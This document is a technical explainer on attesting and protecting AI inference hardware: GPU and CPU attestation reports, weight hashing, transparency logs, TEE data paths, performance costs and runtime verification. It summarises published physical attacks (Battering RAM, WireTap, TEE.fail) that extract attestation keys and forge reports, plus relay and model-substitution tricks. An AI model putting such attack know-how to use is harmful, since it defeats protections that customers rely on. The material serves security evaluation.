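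The CPU's report has to cover the driver and everything else in the virtual machine. On Intel TDX, the CPU measures the machine's initial contents at launch. Later measurements go into runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), which follow the same extend rule as a TPM's registers. Cohere documents what its service records in three of them. The report also has a field called REPORT_DATA, where software can put any data to be signed.

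| Evidence | What it covers | What computes the value |
|---|---|---|
| GPU report | GPU firmware, fuses and hardware settings | The GPU |
| CPU launch measurement | Initial contents of the virtual machine | The CPU's TDX mechanism |
| RTMR1 and RTMR2 | Kernel, boot parameters, operating system components | Boot software in the virtual machine |
| RTMR3 | Workload, such as the inference program and its configuration | Software in the virtual machine |
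| REPORT_DATA | Anything short, such as a nonce or a hash | Software in the virtual machine |

For the last two rows, the CPU's signature shows only that software inside the virtual machine supplied the value. These rows look as authoritative as the others because the CPU signs them all with the same key.

### Does the report include a hash of the weights?

In *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, an article on hardware trust in accelerators, Google Cloud architect Rajwade (2026) writes that the hardware's signed document includes "a hash of the model weights". An orchestrator compares the hash with a known-good value and stops the workload if a single bit differs.

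The attestation report that an H100 produces does not cover the model's weights. They are missing from NVIDIA's list of what is measured, and the usual procedure attests the GPU before giving it any work, when the weights are not yet in its memory. The CPU does not hash them automatically either. According to the documentation of Tinfoil, a company that runs models in confidential virtual machines, attestation covers the code and configuration present at boot, whereas weights usually load from disk afterwards.

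Software can make the statement true of the combined evidence, and *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes one way to do this. The boot measurements and a log of measured files identify an open-source inference server. The server reads the weights, computes their hash *d*, and then places *d* in REPORT_DATA, adds it to the log, or extends RTMR3 with it.

The register would accept any *d*. A dishonest server could hash the promised file but load weights that take less compute to run, and the hardware would sign the result. The verifier can trust *d* only if the other measurements establish which server program ran, and somebody has read that program and found that it hashes the same weights it loads. The verifier must be able to trust the kernel and driver beneath the server in the same way.

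Tinfoil moves the check from the server to the kernel. According to Tinfoil (2026), its tool Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of the weights, divides them into blocks and hashes each block. It then repeatedly hashes groups of hashes until one root hash remains. The kernel receives this root when the virtual machine boots. A Linux feature called dm-verity uses the root to check each block as it is read from disk, so a swapped file causes a read error. If the weights are open, anyone can run Modelwrap and confirm that the root belongs to the right model. The customer still has to trust the kernel to enforce the check and the server to read its weights from the protected disk.

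Proprietary weights are harder to verify, because the customer cannot recompute the hash and learns only that it matches the operator's commitment. In *Attestable Audit*, an attested auditing program tests the weights inside a confidential virtual machine. The resulting certificate links the hash to a property, such as a score for resistance to prompt injection.

Large models also take time to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing them on the GPU, which can process many blocks in parallel. Doing so adds the GPU's hashing code to the trusted computing base.

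### From a valid report to an answer

Suppose the customer receives valid reports, including the expected hash of the weights, and then an answer to a prompt. To conclude that the answer came from those weights, the customer needs five premises:

1. The signing keys are genuine, and only the attested devices hold them.
2. The reference values describe acceptable code.
3. That code loaded the stated weights.
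4. Nothing relevant changed afterwards.
5. The answer came from the attested session.

The certificates support the claim that the keys are genuine, but they show only what the manufacturer did at the factory. A thief may have extracted a key since then, and revocation helps only once the manufacturer knows about the theft. Birkholz and colleagues mention a narrower form of trust, in which the verifier stores the keys of particular devices instead of accepting every device the manufacturer endorses. If the auditor in the example recorded the keys of the eight GPUs during a visit to the data centre, a key stolen from another H100 would not let the thief impersonate any of them. The auditor would have to update the recorded keys whenever the operator replaced a GPU.

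Reference values are the weakest premise for most customers. A match shows that the provider of the values recognises the code, but not that the code is safe or current. The example output on an IETF wiki page about NVIDIA's manifest service includes driver version 535.104.05, which is older than the versions Gu and colleagues tested (550 and 570). A verifier that requires recent software therefore has to set its own minimum version. Cohere's guide treats outdated Intel platform firmware as a warning instead of a failure, which is sensible for keeping a service running but leaves customers to check the security advisories themselves.

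Even non-malicious code may load the weights in a form the customer doesn't expect. A server can hash the right file and then quantise the weights while copying them to the GPU, and the hash would still be correct. An adapter, a small additional set of weights, can also change a model's behaviour without altering the main file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the adapter in its hash partly because the adapter is part of the model that runs. A careful verifier would also want a measured configuration that fixes the number format.

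That same design hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the hash for every later answer. This is efficient, but the stored hash would not change if a Rowhammer attack later flipped bits in the weights. Tinfoil's disk check would not detect the change either, because it only checks data as it is read from the disk. A new nonce shows that the report is recent, but the measurement in it may be weeks old.

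The last premise fails if the customer is connected to a different machine. The operator could attest one server that runs the promised model and send most prompts to a cheaper server. To prevent this, the virtual machine can put the public key of its encrypted connection in REPORT_DATA, and the customer can refuse any connection that uses another key. But the attested server could still forward the prompt to a cheaper model and return the answer through the correct connection. The customer can rule this out only by knowing what the server's code does. A signed receipt for each answer would record a model name, but whether that name is correct also depends on the code.

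*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses "computational integrity" to mean assurance that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Attestation can support such a claim, but the hardware signs only facts about the machine. Inferring from those facts that the output came from the stated computation depends on people having examined the software, so a customer who sees only matching hashes has little reason to draw that conclusion.

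### Publishing the reference values

Two practices make that examination possible for people outside the company. The first is a reproducible build. Developers fix the compiler version, timestamps and anything else that could change the output, so that everyone who compiles the same source code gets identical bytes. A reviewer can then read the source, compile it and check that the hash of the result matches the attested measurement. Without reproducibility, a company could publish harmless source code and deploy something else undetected.

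The second is a public log of measurements to which the company can only add entries. The customer's software will not connect to any machine whose measurement is not in the log. The company can still write a malicious version of its own software, but it has to publish that version's hash before customers' software will connect to a machine running it.

Apple adopted this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too large for an iPhone to handle. Apple said it would record the measurements of every production release in an append-only log and publish the software images for researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the phone checks that a server's attested measurements appear in the log and encrypts the request to the keys of servers that pass.

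Suppose a government orders Apple to run a version of its server software that copies one person's requests. Apple could build it, but that person's phone would reject the servers unless the version appeared in the log, where everyone could see the entry and ask for the image. Trusted Computing Group describes a similar threat, in which a state compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, and uses it to argue that an unexplained hash means nothing to a customer. It adds that a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software. Apple committed to releasing complete images but only part of the source code, so researchers mostly have to analyse compiled programs, which is slower and more error-prone than reading source code. Apple also makes the chips and certifies their keys, and the log does not protect against a false certificate.

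Smaller companies can use a shared log. Tinfoil uses an automated job on GitHub to build each release and record the expected measurements in the public log of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Customers' software compares the attested values with that record. Unless an outsider can reproduce the build, customers have to trust that GitHub compiled the source it was given.

Most of the GPU's firmware is closed source, so outsiders could not rebuild it. A public log could still show that every customer gets the same version.

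### Attesting a whole rack

The eight-GPU server is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it for the verifier. Google Cloud has separate evidence formats for a single GPU, for the protected PCIe mode and for several GPUs passed to one virtual machine, and its reports can also cover NVLink switches. Network cards are starting to provide evidence too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists hashes of firmware and configuration among the measurements of the ConnectX-8 card.

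A complete set of valid reports still does not show that the devices form one machine. In a relay attack, a dishonest host forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns its answer. In a substitution attack, the host presents one device for attestation and gives the work to another. These attacks are easier to miss when different services verify different devices. In the design that Intel documents, Intel's service checks the virtual machine and NVIDIA's checks the GPU, so something must connect the two approvals. An encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU can do this if its keys depend on the identity that the GPU attested. A rack needs such a link for every GPU, CPU and switch, and the evidence may still omit settings of the fabric that connects them.

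NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one rack. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, say the company has a confidential-computing solution that spans several nodes of such a system. They also list problems the industry has not solved: inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and how to bind separate components so that relay and substitution attacks fail. A buyer in late 2026 should therefore ask how a vendor ties a rack's reports together, as well as whether each device can produce one.

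False alarms become more serious at this scale. If each of 72 GPUs had an independent 0.1% chance of failing attestation for a harmless reason, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999⁷², or about 7%. For 1,000 devices it would be about 63%. One harmless cause is a repair feature on Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels. NVIDIA warned that this repair changes the measurements and that drivers before version 550.127.05 reject the repaired GPU.

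The Trusted Computing Group notes that large AI computers need almost every component working, and that a wrong attestation result can lead operators to reject hardware worth millions. Operators who see frequent false alarms have a strong incentive to loosen the policy or ignore failures. If they do, they would accept firmware altered by an attacker along with harmless changes such as repaired memory.

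## How trusted execution environments protect a running model, and how they fail

A customer can use attestation to find out which code a server loaded, but attestation doesn't stop the host from reading the prompt or changing the weights once that code is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent both.

### What makes something a TEE

A TEE combines isolation, memory protection and attestation. Isolation means that the hardware stops other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from accessing what is inside the TEE. Memory protection covers data in memory modules outside the processor chip, where someone could read it without going through the processor. Attestation gives a remote customer evidence that isolation and memory protection are switched on.

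Memory protection consists of confidentiality and integrity, and either can fail without the other. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* defines confidentiality as encryption with keys that the host never possesses, and integrity as hardware detection of corruption, replay or remapping. In a replay, an attacker saves an encrypted value and puts it back later. The old value still decrypts correctly, so encryption alone does not reveal the change.

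Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. A model server also needs an operating system and a GPU driver, so it usually runs in a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, which protect the whole virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain that each virtual machine gets its own temporary key, which an engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt data written to main memory. The data is therefore encrypted on the memory modules but remains in plaintext in the CPU's registers and caches.

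Network cards and disks cannot read this private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts data for them and puts it in a staging buffer, a region of ordinary memory that both it and the devices can access. This is enough for devices that only store or transfer data, but a GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs a key and a protected place for the plaintext.

GPU confidential computing provides both, and NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the first commercial version. It works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Most of the GPU's memory becomes a compute protected region, which the host cannot access.

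### A prompt's route through the protected machine

Suppose the operator's serving program runs in a confidential virtual machine with one H100. At start-up, the driver and the GPU establish a shared secret and derive session keys from it. A prompt then takes this route.

1. The network card puts the customer's encrypted prompt in shared memory. The serving program copies it into private memory and decrypts it there.
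2. The program splits the prompt into tokens. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts them with a session key and writes the result to a staging buffer. The weights took the same route earlier.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The program sends the GPU its instructions through separate protected channels.
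5. The arithmetic units run the model on plaintext. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has touched the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all memory outside, so a faulty program cannot simply write the prompt somewhere the host can read.
6. A copy engine encrypts the answer and puts it in a staging buffer. The virtual machine decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the customer's connection.

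Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so a host that replays an old message fails the check in step 3.

Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of steps 2 and 4, because those parts happen inside CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source platform for GPU programs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* has direct evidence for the copying, on a Blackwell GPU. It counted 17,505 calls to a decryption routine on the CPU during a transfer of 8.25 GiB from the GPU. Together the calls processed 8.44 GiB, so the CPU was evidently decrypting everything the GPU sent.

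| Where the data is | State | What keeps the host out |
|---|---|---|
| CPU registers and caches | Plaintext | Isolation by the CPU |
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted | A key inside the CPU |
| Staging buffers and PCIe | Encrypted, except for some control data | Session keys |
| GPU memory and arithmetic units | Plaintext | A firewall in the GPU, and the chip package |
| NVLink | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | On Hopper, only physical control of the links |

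Accounts differ on whether data in the GPU's memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* describes the weights as encrypted, while Gu and colleagues, and Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the memory holds plaintext protected by a firewall. The firewall account is better supported because Gu and colleagues investigated the design itself, whereas the *Benchmarking* paper assumes the security guarantee holds and measures only the performance overhead.

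Gu and colleagues tested the H100's firewall by reading the whole 16 MB address range through which a host accesses the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. With protection on, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what the registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exposed ones matter.

### Who counts as an attacker

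Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control the whole host, alter traffic between CPU and GPU, and reflash or unplug the GPU. The model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package.

The virtual machine controls the GPU, and everything inside it counts as trusted, so an attacker who breaks into it doesn't need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications on security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX. AMD and Intel have to address these flaws by updating firmware and microcode (the CPU's internal instructions). A customer's verifier should therefore reject CPUs that lack the latest updates, even if the GPU's report passes every check.

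### What leaks between CPU and GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and examined each for leaks and tampering. They used one H100 in an AMD server, with two versions of NVIDIA's driver.

Researchers found the clearest weakness in the channel that carries commands from the driver to the GPU System Processor (GSP). The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its metadata in plaintext, including sequence numbers and the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host can use this metadata to follow activity on the channel and sometimes guess the type of command. It could also change the pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands without being able to read them.

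The duration of a memory transfer to or from the GSP gives some indication of its size. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the life of a virtual machine, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. Reports of memory errors leak less because the GSP encrypts them, so the host can see only that a new one has arrived.

Two more routes depend on SEC2, the GPU's security processor. One sets up the shared address space between CPU and GPU, and the other erases GPU memory before reuse. The driver signs the commands on both routes, so SEC2 can reject altered ones, but the host can read them. SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies, so the signal that an erasure has finished is open to tampering. A forged signal could in principle lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early. Gu and colleagues describe this tampering as possible but did not build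 an attack that uses it.

The remaining route is CUDA, which carries the prompts, the weights and the programs that process them. Because the software is closed, Gu and colleagues rated both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown. Customers therefore have the least outside evidence about the route that matters most to them. Nothing the researchers found on the other five routes exposed a prompt or a weight. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping and hiding the differences in timing.

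### From one GPU to a rack

A large model needs several GPUs, and NVIDIA has treated the links between them differently in each generation.

| Mode | What one tenant gets | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | One GPU | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | The whole group of connected GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU | One, two, four or eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as NVIDIA describes it | Up to a rack of 72 GPUs | Encrypted |

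Hopper's first software releases allowed only one protected GPU per virtual machine. Protected PCIe later allowed several, but it encrypts only PCIe traffic. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed and compensated by giving the whole group of GPUs to one tenant. This keeps other tenants out but does not stop someone who can tap the NVLink switches, and the data-centre company in the example has the physical access to try.

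On Blackwell, tenants can share the switches. Yin and Wang, of the confidential-computing company Phala, tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 GB a second. Two tenants with two GPUs each ran at the same time, and each saw only its own pair. Four-GPU tenants started up and passed attestation, but Yin and Wang did not run programs on them, and a bug on the host blocked their eight-GPU test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* reports running models across eight B200 GPUs with NVLink encryption, so the eight-GPU configuration works on at least one Blackwell server.

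Yin and Wang also found that a tenant cannot verify how traffic between its GPUs is routed. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, a program on the host, decides which GPUs belong together and programs the routing tables in the NVLink switches. The tenant can verify its virtual machine and GPUs and see that the links are healthy, but no signed report covers the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables. Encryption should limit the damage, because misrouted traffic would arrive as ciphertext. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested virtual machine and signing the routing tables. Until someone does this, confidential tenants with several B300 GPUs, unlike those with only one, have to trust the host to control where their traffic can go.

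NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin has the first TEE to cover a whole rack, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security domain. It says the system encrypts traffic between CPUs and GPUs, among GPUs, and to other devices at close to normal speed. Neither of the Blackwell studies tested Vera Rubin, and in June 2026 NVIDIA's own engineers still listed binding a rack's components together as an industry-wide problem.

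NVIDIA says customers can check the running workload, hardware and firmware against reference values that NVIDIA supplies. It can supply these values for its own firmware, but it cannot know the correct hash for an operator's private serving program or model. On a Hopper server, the CPU's report and the GPU's report come from different manufacturers. The Vera Rubin rack uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPU instead of one from Intel or AMD, so a customer who doubts NVIDIA has no second manufacturer's report to consult.

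NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which an AI company runs its models on dedicated machines and keeps the infrastructure provider out. This suits a company that wants to protect its weights from the provider, but it does not protect customers from the company, which is inside the boundary.

### Link encryption and TDISP

The staging buffers exist because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. All data passing between the two goes through shared memory, and software has to encrypt it correctly on every route. Most of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found occur where older driver code still leaves some data exposed.

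Intel and AMD are working on a more direct path, called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO respectively, that combines three standards. SPDM, which already carries attestation messages, authenticates the device. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts all traffic on a PCIe link in the hardware at each end, so a bus analyser records only ciphertext. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts and later releases a device.

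When the host assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, a trusted component on the CPU side contacts its counterpart in the GPU. The CPU-side component checks the GPU's identity and measurements against a policy, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the GPU. If accepted, the GPU may read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. The CPU's memory-management hardware limits the GPU to that virtual machine's memory, and a marker on each PCIe packet distinguishes trusted traffic from other traffic.

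This removes the staging buffers and much of the software encryption, but it also makes the GPU part of the virtual machine's trusted computing base. Hostile firmware on an accepted GPU could access main memory that today's design blocks it from reaching. IDE does not prevent this, because it protects data only on the link, and the devices at both ends handle plaintext.

Gu and colleagues note that Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers as of NVIDIA's driver version 590. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. A buyer who sees TDISP on a data sheet should ask whether the CPU, GPU, driver and operating system being offered all support it already.

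### What the protection costs

Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how much confidential computing reduces throughput on Blackwell. Yin and Wang report that model serving loses 13–27%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing*, by two authors at the company Confidential.ai, reports a loss of 1–3% on a well-configured server and 30–40% on standard software.

| Workload | GPUs | Loss with protection on |
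|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | One B300 | 0.2% |
| Two dense models, default settings | One B300 | 13–14% |
| Two mixture-of-experts models, default settings | One B300 | 25–28% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | One B200 | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 11–13% more time per step |

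(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and a dense model uses all of them.)

The studies agree on the cause. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed, and the losses come from traffic in and out of it. To produce each token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* gives the cost of submitting one as 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. A test model that needed about 185 jobs per step took 6.79 milliseconds a step instead of 4.51, and the extra time per job explains nearly all of the difference:

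185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms.

Submitting the whole step as one bundle avoids most of this slowdown, cutting it from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04 in a synthetic test.

Copying data between the GPU and CPU is the other problem. Serving software normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In protected mode the program has to wait for each copy, so this optimisation slows the program down. When Yin and Wang switched it off, one model's speed rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, compared with 4,522 on an unprotected machine. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8 by moving the weights through several protected sessions at once.

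Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. On the B200s, encryption took 11–18% of the bandwidth for direct copies between GPUs and made small writes about four times slower. For all-reduce, the operation that adds up partial results from several GPUs, the *Benchmarking* paper states a loss of about 10%, although its figures of 156 GB a second with encryption and 185 without imply 16%. Customers notice the slowdown less when answers are long, because reading the prompt causes most of the traffic that encryption slows. The MiniMax model lost 14.4% of its throughput with answers of 256 tokens and about 1% with answers of 2,048 tokens.

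NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. The tuned results support this as a best case, but an operator who turns on protection without tuning anything else should expect considerably lower performance. Both studies are limited, because most of Yin and Wang's headline figures come from single runs and the *Benchmarking* paper uses two different models to compare performance before and after the software was patched.

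The slowdown from frequently switching models is harder to reduce. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that an H100 that kept swapping three models in and out of memory had 45–70% higher throughput without protection. With a 40-second deadline, the protected machine completed about half of the requests in time and the unprotected one about 70%. Yin and Wang's faster loading might narrow this gap, but nobody has tested it with this kind of swapping.

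This overhead matters for security because it gives operators a reason to leave protection off. In the example, the operator loses throughput to give the customer privacy.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat CPU TEEs with cheap equipment. All three require someone to open the server and put a device between the CPU and its memory modules.

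| Attack | Memory | TEEs broken | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

Battering RAM, developed by KU Leuven researchers with British colleagues, broke both the confidentiality and the integrity of protected memory. KU Leuven says the researchers extracted sensitive information from protected servers, and the researchers' own summary describes corrupting and replaying encrypted memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke confidentiality. According to Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, both attacks defeated attestation as well as confidentiality. An attacker who can read a TEE's secrets can also read the keys that sign its attestation reports.

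In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that servers with memory newer than DDR4 are also vulnerable. It comes from the same universities as WireTap, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. According to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), they extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines "in trusted status". They also broke SEV-SNP even when it used Ciphertext Hiding, a newer AMD protection that limits what the host can see of encrypted memory.

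*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a later forum post, states that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that the researchers forged a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements, which passed verification at UpToDate, Intel's highest trust level. A customer who received such a report could check the signature, the certificates and the patch level and find nothing wrong. The attacker chooses the measurements, so a forged report could also match the customer's reference values.

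#### Why GPU attestation fell too

The Hacker News reports that the attackers used keys from the CPU, without needing one from the GPU, to undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

A genuine GPU can accurately report that it is in protected mode, but only the CPU's report covers the driver, which holds the keys to the GPU's traffic. An operator with a stolen CPU key can run the driver in an ordinary virtual machine, read everything the driver handles, and sign a report falsely stating that the virtual machine is confidential.

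Keeping a list of known devices helps against keys stolen from other machines, but not if the owner of a listed server extracts that server's own key. The owner can then forge reports signed with the key that the customer expects.

The GPU's memory stores its contents in plaintext, but it fared better than the CPU's because HBM sits inside the chip package, with no exposed modules to put a device under. NVIDIA's Vera CPU, by contrast, keeps its main memory on replaceable modules, so a buyer of a Vera Rubin rack would want to know whether anyone has tried such attacks on it.

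#### How the vendors replied

*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. According to the forum post, Intel takes the same position, and new microcode cannot repair the memory-encryption engine. SC Media also reported that neither company intended to issue a mitigation. SecurityWeek had described a similarly unconcerned response to Battering RAM. The weakness is therefore likely to be permanent in servers already in use, and a lasting repair would need new hardware.

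Intel and AMD are being consistent, since their threat models already excluded such attacks. But NVIDIA's white paper on Blackwell and Hopper lists attacks using devices on the main-memory bus among the basic physical attacks that its design should stop. The design relies on Intel's or AMD's CPU to stop them, and both companies decline to promise that it will. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper would have expected protection that no vendor was offering.

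These attacks require physical access to the server, so the TEE still protects against network intruders, other tenants and rogue administrators working remotely. If the operator rents the machine from a large cloud company, the customer can rely on that company's guards, cameras and reputation. But an operator that owns the machine has physical access to it, and the operator's claim is the one the customer needs to check. An attestation report does not prove which building a server is in or who has been near it, so the customer needs other evidence, such as an auditor's inspection or tamper-evident seals.

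### Criteria for a working TEE

An evaluator can test isolation by acting as the host. With full control of the hypervisor, the evaluator tries to read and change the virtual machine's memory, the GPU's memory and the GPU's control registers, and every attempt should fail. The test should include the GPU because an operator can run a confidential virtual machine with the GPU in its ordinary mode, in which case the prompt is protected only until it leaves the CPU. Ordinary virtual machines fail this test because they isolate tenants from each other but not from the host.

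The evaluator of memory protection should check separately whether the design hides data, detects changed data, and detects old data that someone has put back. These protections may differ between main memory, GPU memory, PCIe and NVLink. An encrypted disk or network connection is not a TEE, because it leaves the data readable while a program uses it.

Attestation has to cover every component inside the boundary and show that debugging is off. On the B300, the attestation evidence does not cover the switches' routing tables, so a careful evaluator would record the host's Fabric Manager as a trusted component.

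All of these results hold only for a stated attacker. A vendor should say whether the protection works against someone with a device on the memory bus. If the vendor gives an answer such as "physical attacks are out of scope", the buyer should ask who has physical access.

### Protected computation can still be wrong

Georgia Tech's page for *TEE.fail* lists "correctness of computation" among the promises that TEEs make, next to privacy and integrity. The promise holds only in a narrow sense. Let *P* be the program that ran, *w* the weights it loaded and *x* the prompt. If the TEE works as designed, the customer can believe that the answer is

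*P*(*x*, *w*),

with no interference from outside. The operator claims something more specific, namely that the answer is

*M*(*x*, *W*),

where *M* is the promised model's calculation and *W* the published weights. To get from one to the other, the customer needs to know that *P* carries out *M*, that *w* equals *W*, and that the chip executed *P* correctly. Isolation establishes none of these.

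The Blackwell studies illustrate that the hardware protects a model in the same way whatever its weights are. Together, they ran well over a dozen models from several companies in protected mode, in formats from 16 bits per weight down to 4. If an operator swaps the promised 16-bit model for a 4-bit copy, the isolation and encryption work as before.

The program can change in less obvious ways. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing* describes a test in which turning on a performance setting made the serving software switch to a different routine for some of the model's 4-bit arithmetic. No attacker was involved, and nothing crossed the TEE's boundary. Throughput stayed the same, and the paper treats the switch as harmless. However, two such routines can round numbers differently, and small differences can occasionally change which token the model picks.

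Hardware faults, such as a defective arithmetic unit or a flipped bit in the memory that holds the weights, can also make the GPU calculate a wrong number inside the protected region. The copy engine then encrypts that number and attaches a valid authentication tag, and the customer receives the wrong answer over a secure connection.

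## What counts as runtime verification

A working root of trust and a working TEE still leave the customer without evidence that an answer came from the promised weights. Vendors offer "runtime integrity" and "verifiable compute", which sound like the missing piece. Neither term has a standard definition, and nor does "runtime hardware-rooted verification", so it is safest to start from the claim that the customer wants checked:

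*Device D, at time t, applied the weights with commitment c to input x and obtained output y.*

Weights and a prompt do not determine an answer on their own. A server usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and it may round numbers or stop early. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which presents a system for proving a model's answers mathematically, therefore writes the relation as

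*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

*W* stands for the weights that match *c*, and *F* for the whole procedure, including the number format and the rules for choosing tokens and stopping. The random seed *r* must come from somewhere other than the server, because an operator who chose the seed could try many and send the answer they liked best.

Claims about which firmware *D* loaded, or who could interfere with it, do not concern *x* or *y*, so they can be true when this claim is false. The reverse is also possible, since an operator with hostile firmware and no TEE could copy every prompt and still run the promised model correctly.

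### The criteria

The evidence has to concern particular computations, though checking a stated sample can be enough. Suppose the operator swaps the model on *k* answers and the auditor checks each answer with probability *f*. The chance of checking at least one swapped answer is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If an operator uses a different model from the one it promised for 300 answers, and an auditor checks a random 1% of all answers, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 300 is about 95%. The operator has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise it could run the promised model only for those.

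The evidence must also cover the weights, the input and the output together. Otherwise, the operator can reuse an answer to another prompt, or compute the right answer and send a different one. The evidence must also depend on the data as it is after loading, since the weights can change after the server hashes them. A checker can ensure this by inspecting the weights in memory, or by testing a result that would be wrong if they had changed.

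A checker should not rely on the software it checks. A simple test is to assume that an attacker controls the serving program and ask whether the check would still report a failure when it should.

The check also needs a stated soundness error, the probability that it accepts a false claim. Vendors sometimes give a false-alarm rate instead, which measures only how often honest operators fail the check.

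Two machines can run the same computation correctly and get different results, because computers round after every step. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, which can change a token, and Solberg notes that a single changed token then changes every later one. A check therefore has to fix the arithmetic exactly or allow a stated tolerance. *TOPLOC* allows a tolerance and uses a summary of the model's intermediate results that takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reports no false alarms or missed changes in its experiments, across several GPU types. However, an attacker can search for changes that the experiments did not include, and any tolerance leaves some room for a calculation that uses less compute and gives results close enough to pass.

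Finally, the verifier needs a reason to believe that the result came from the checker. Either a hardware key signs the result, or the verifier gets it from equipment it controls. This is the "hardware-rooted" part of the phrase.

### Repeated attestation and signed receipts

Even if an operator attested its server every second, most of the measurements would still have been taken at load time, and none would cover a prompt or an answer.

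Software inside a TEE can do better by requesting a signature for each answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this to show that a guardrail (a filter for unsafe or false content) ran before an AI agent replied.

1. An open-source program that contains the guardrail starts in a Nitro enclave, a type of TEE on Amazon's cloud. The platform records the program's hash.
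2. The program loads the developer's private agent, which the platform does not measure.
3. For each message *x*, the program runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response *y*.
4. The program hashes *x* and *y* together, and the platform signs a report with this hash and the program's own.
5. The user recomputes both hashes and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. Producing a report took 98 milliseconds and checking one took 5. Running inside the enclave slowed the guardrails and responses by 25–38%. They give the average slowdown as 34%, which fits one of their two datasets, but the average across all four measurements is about 30%.

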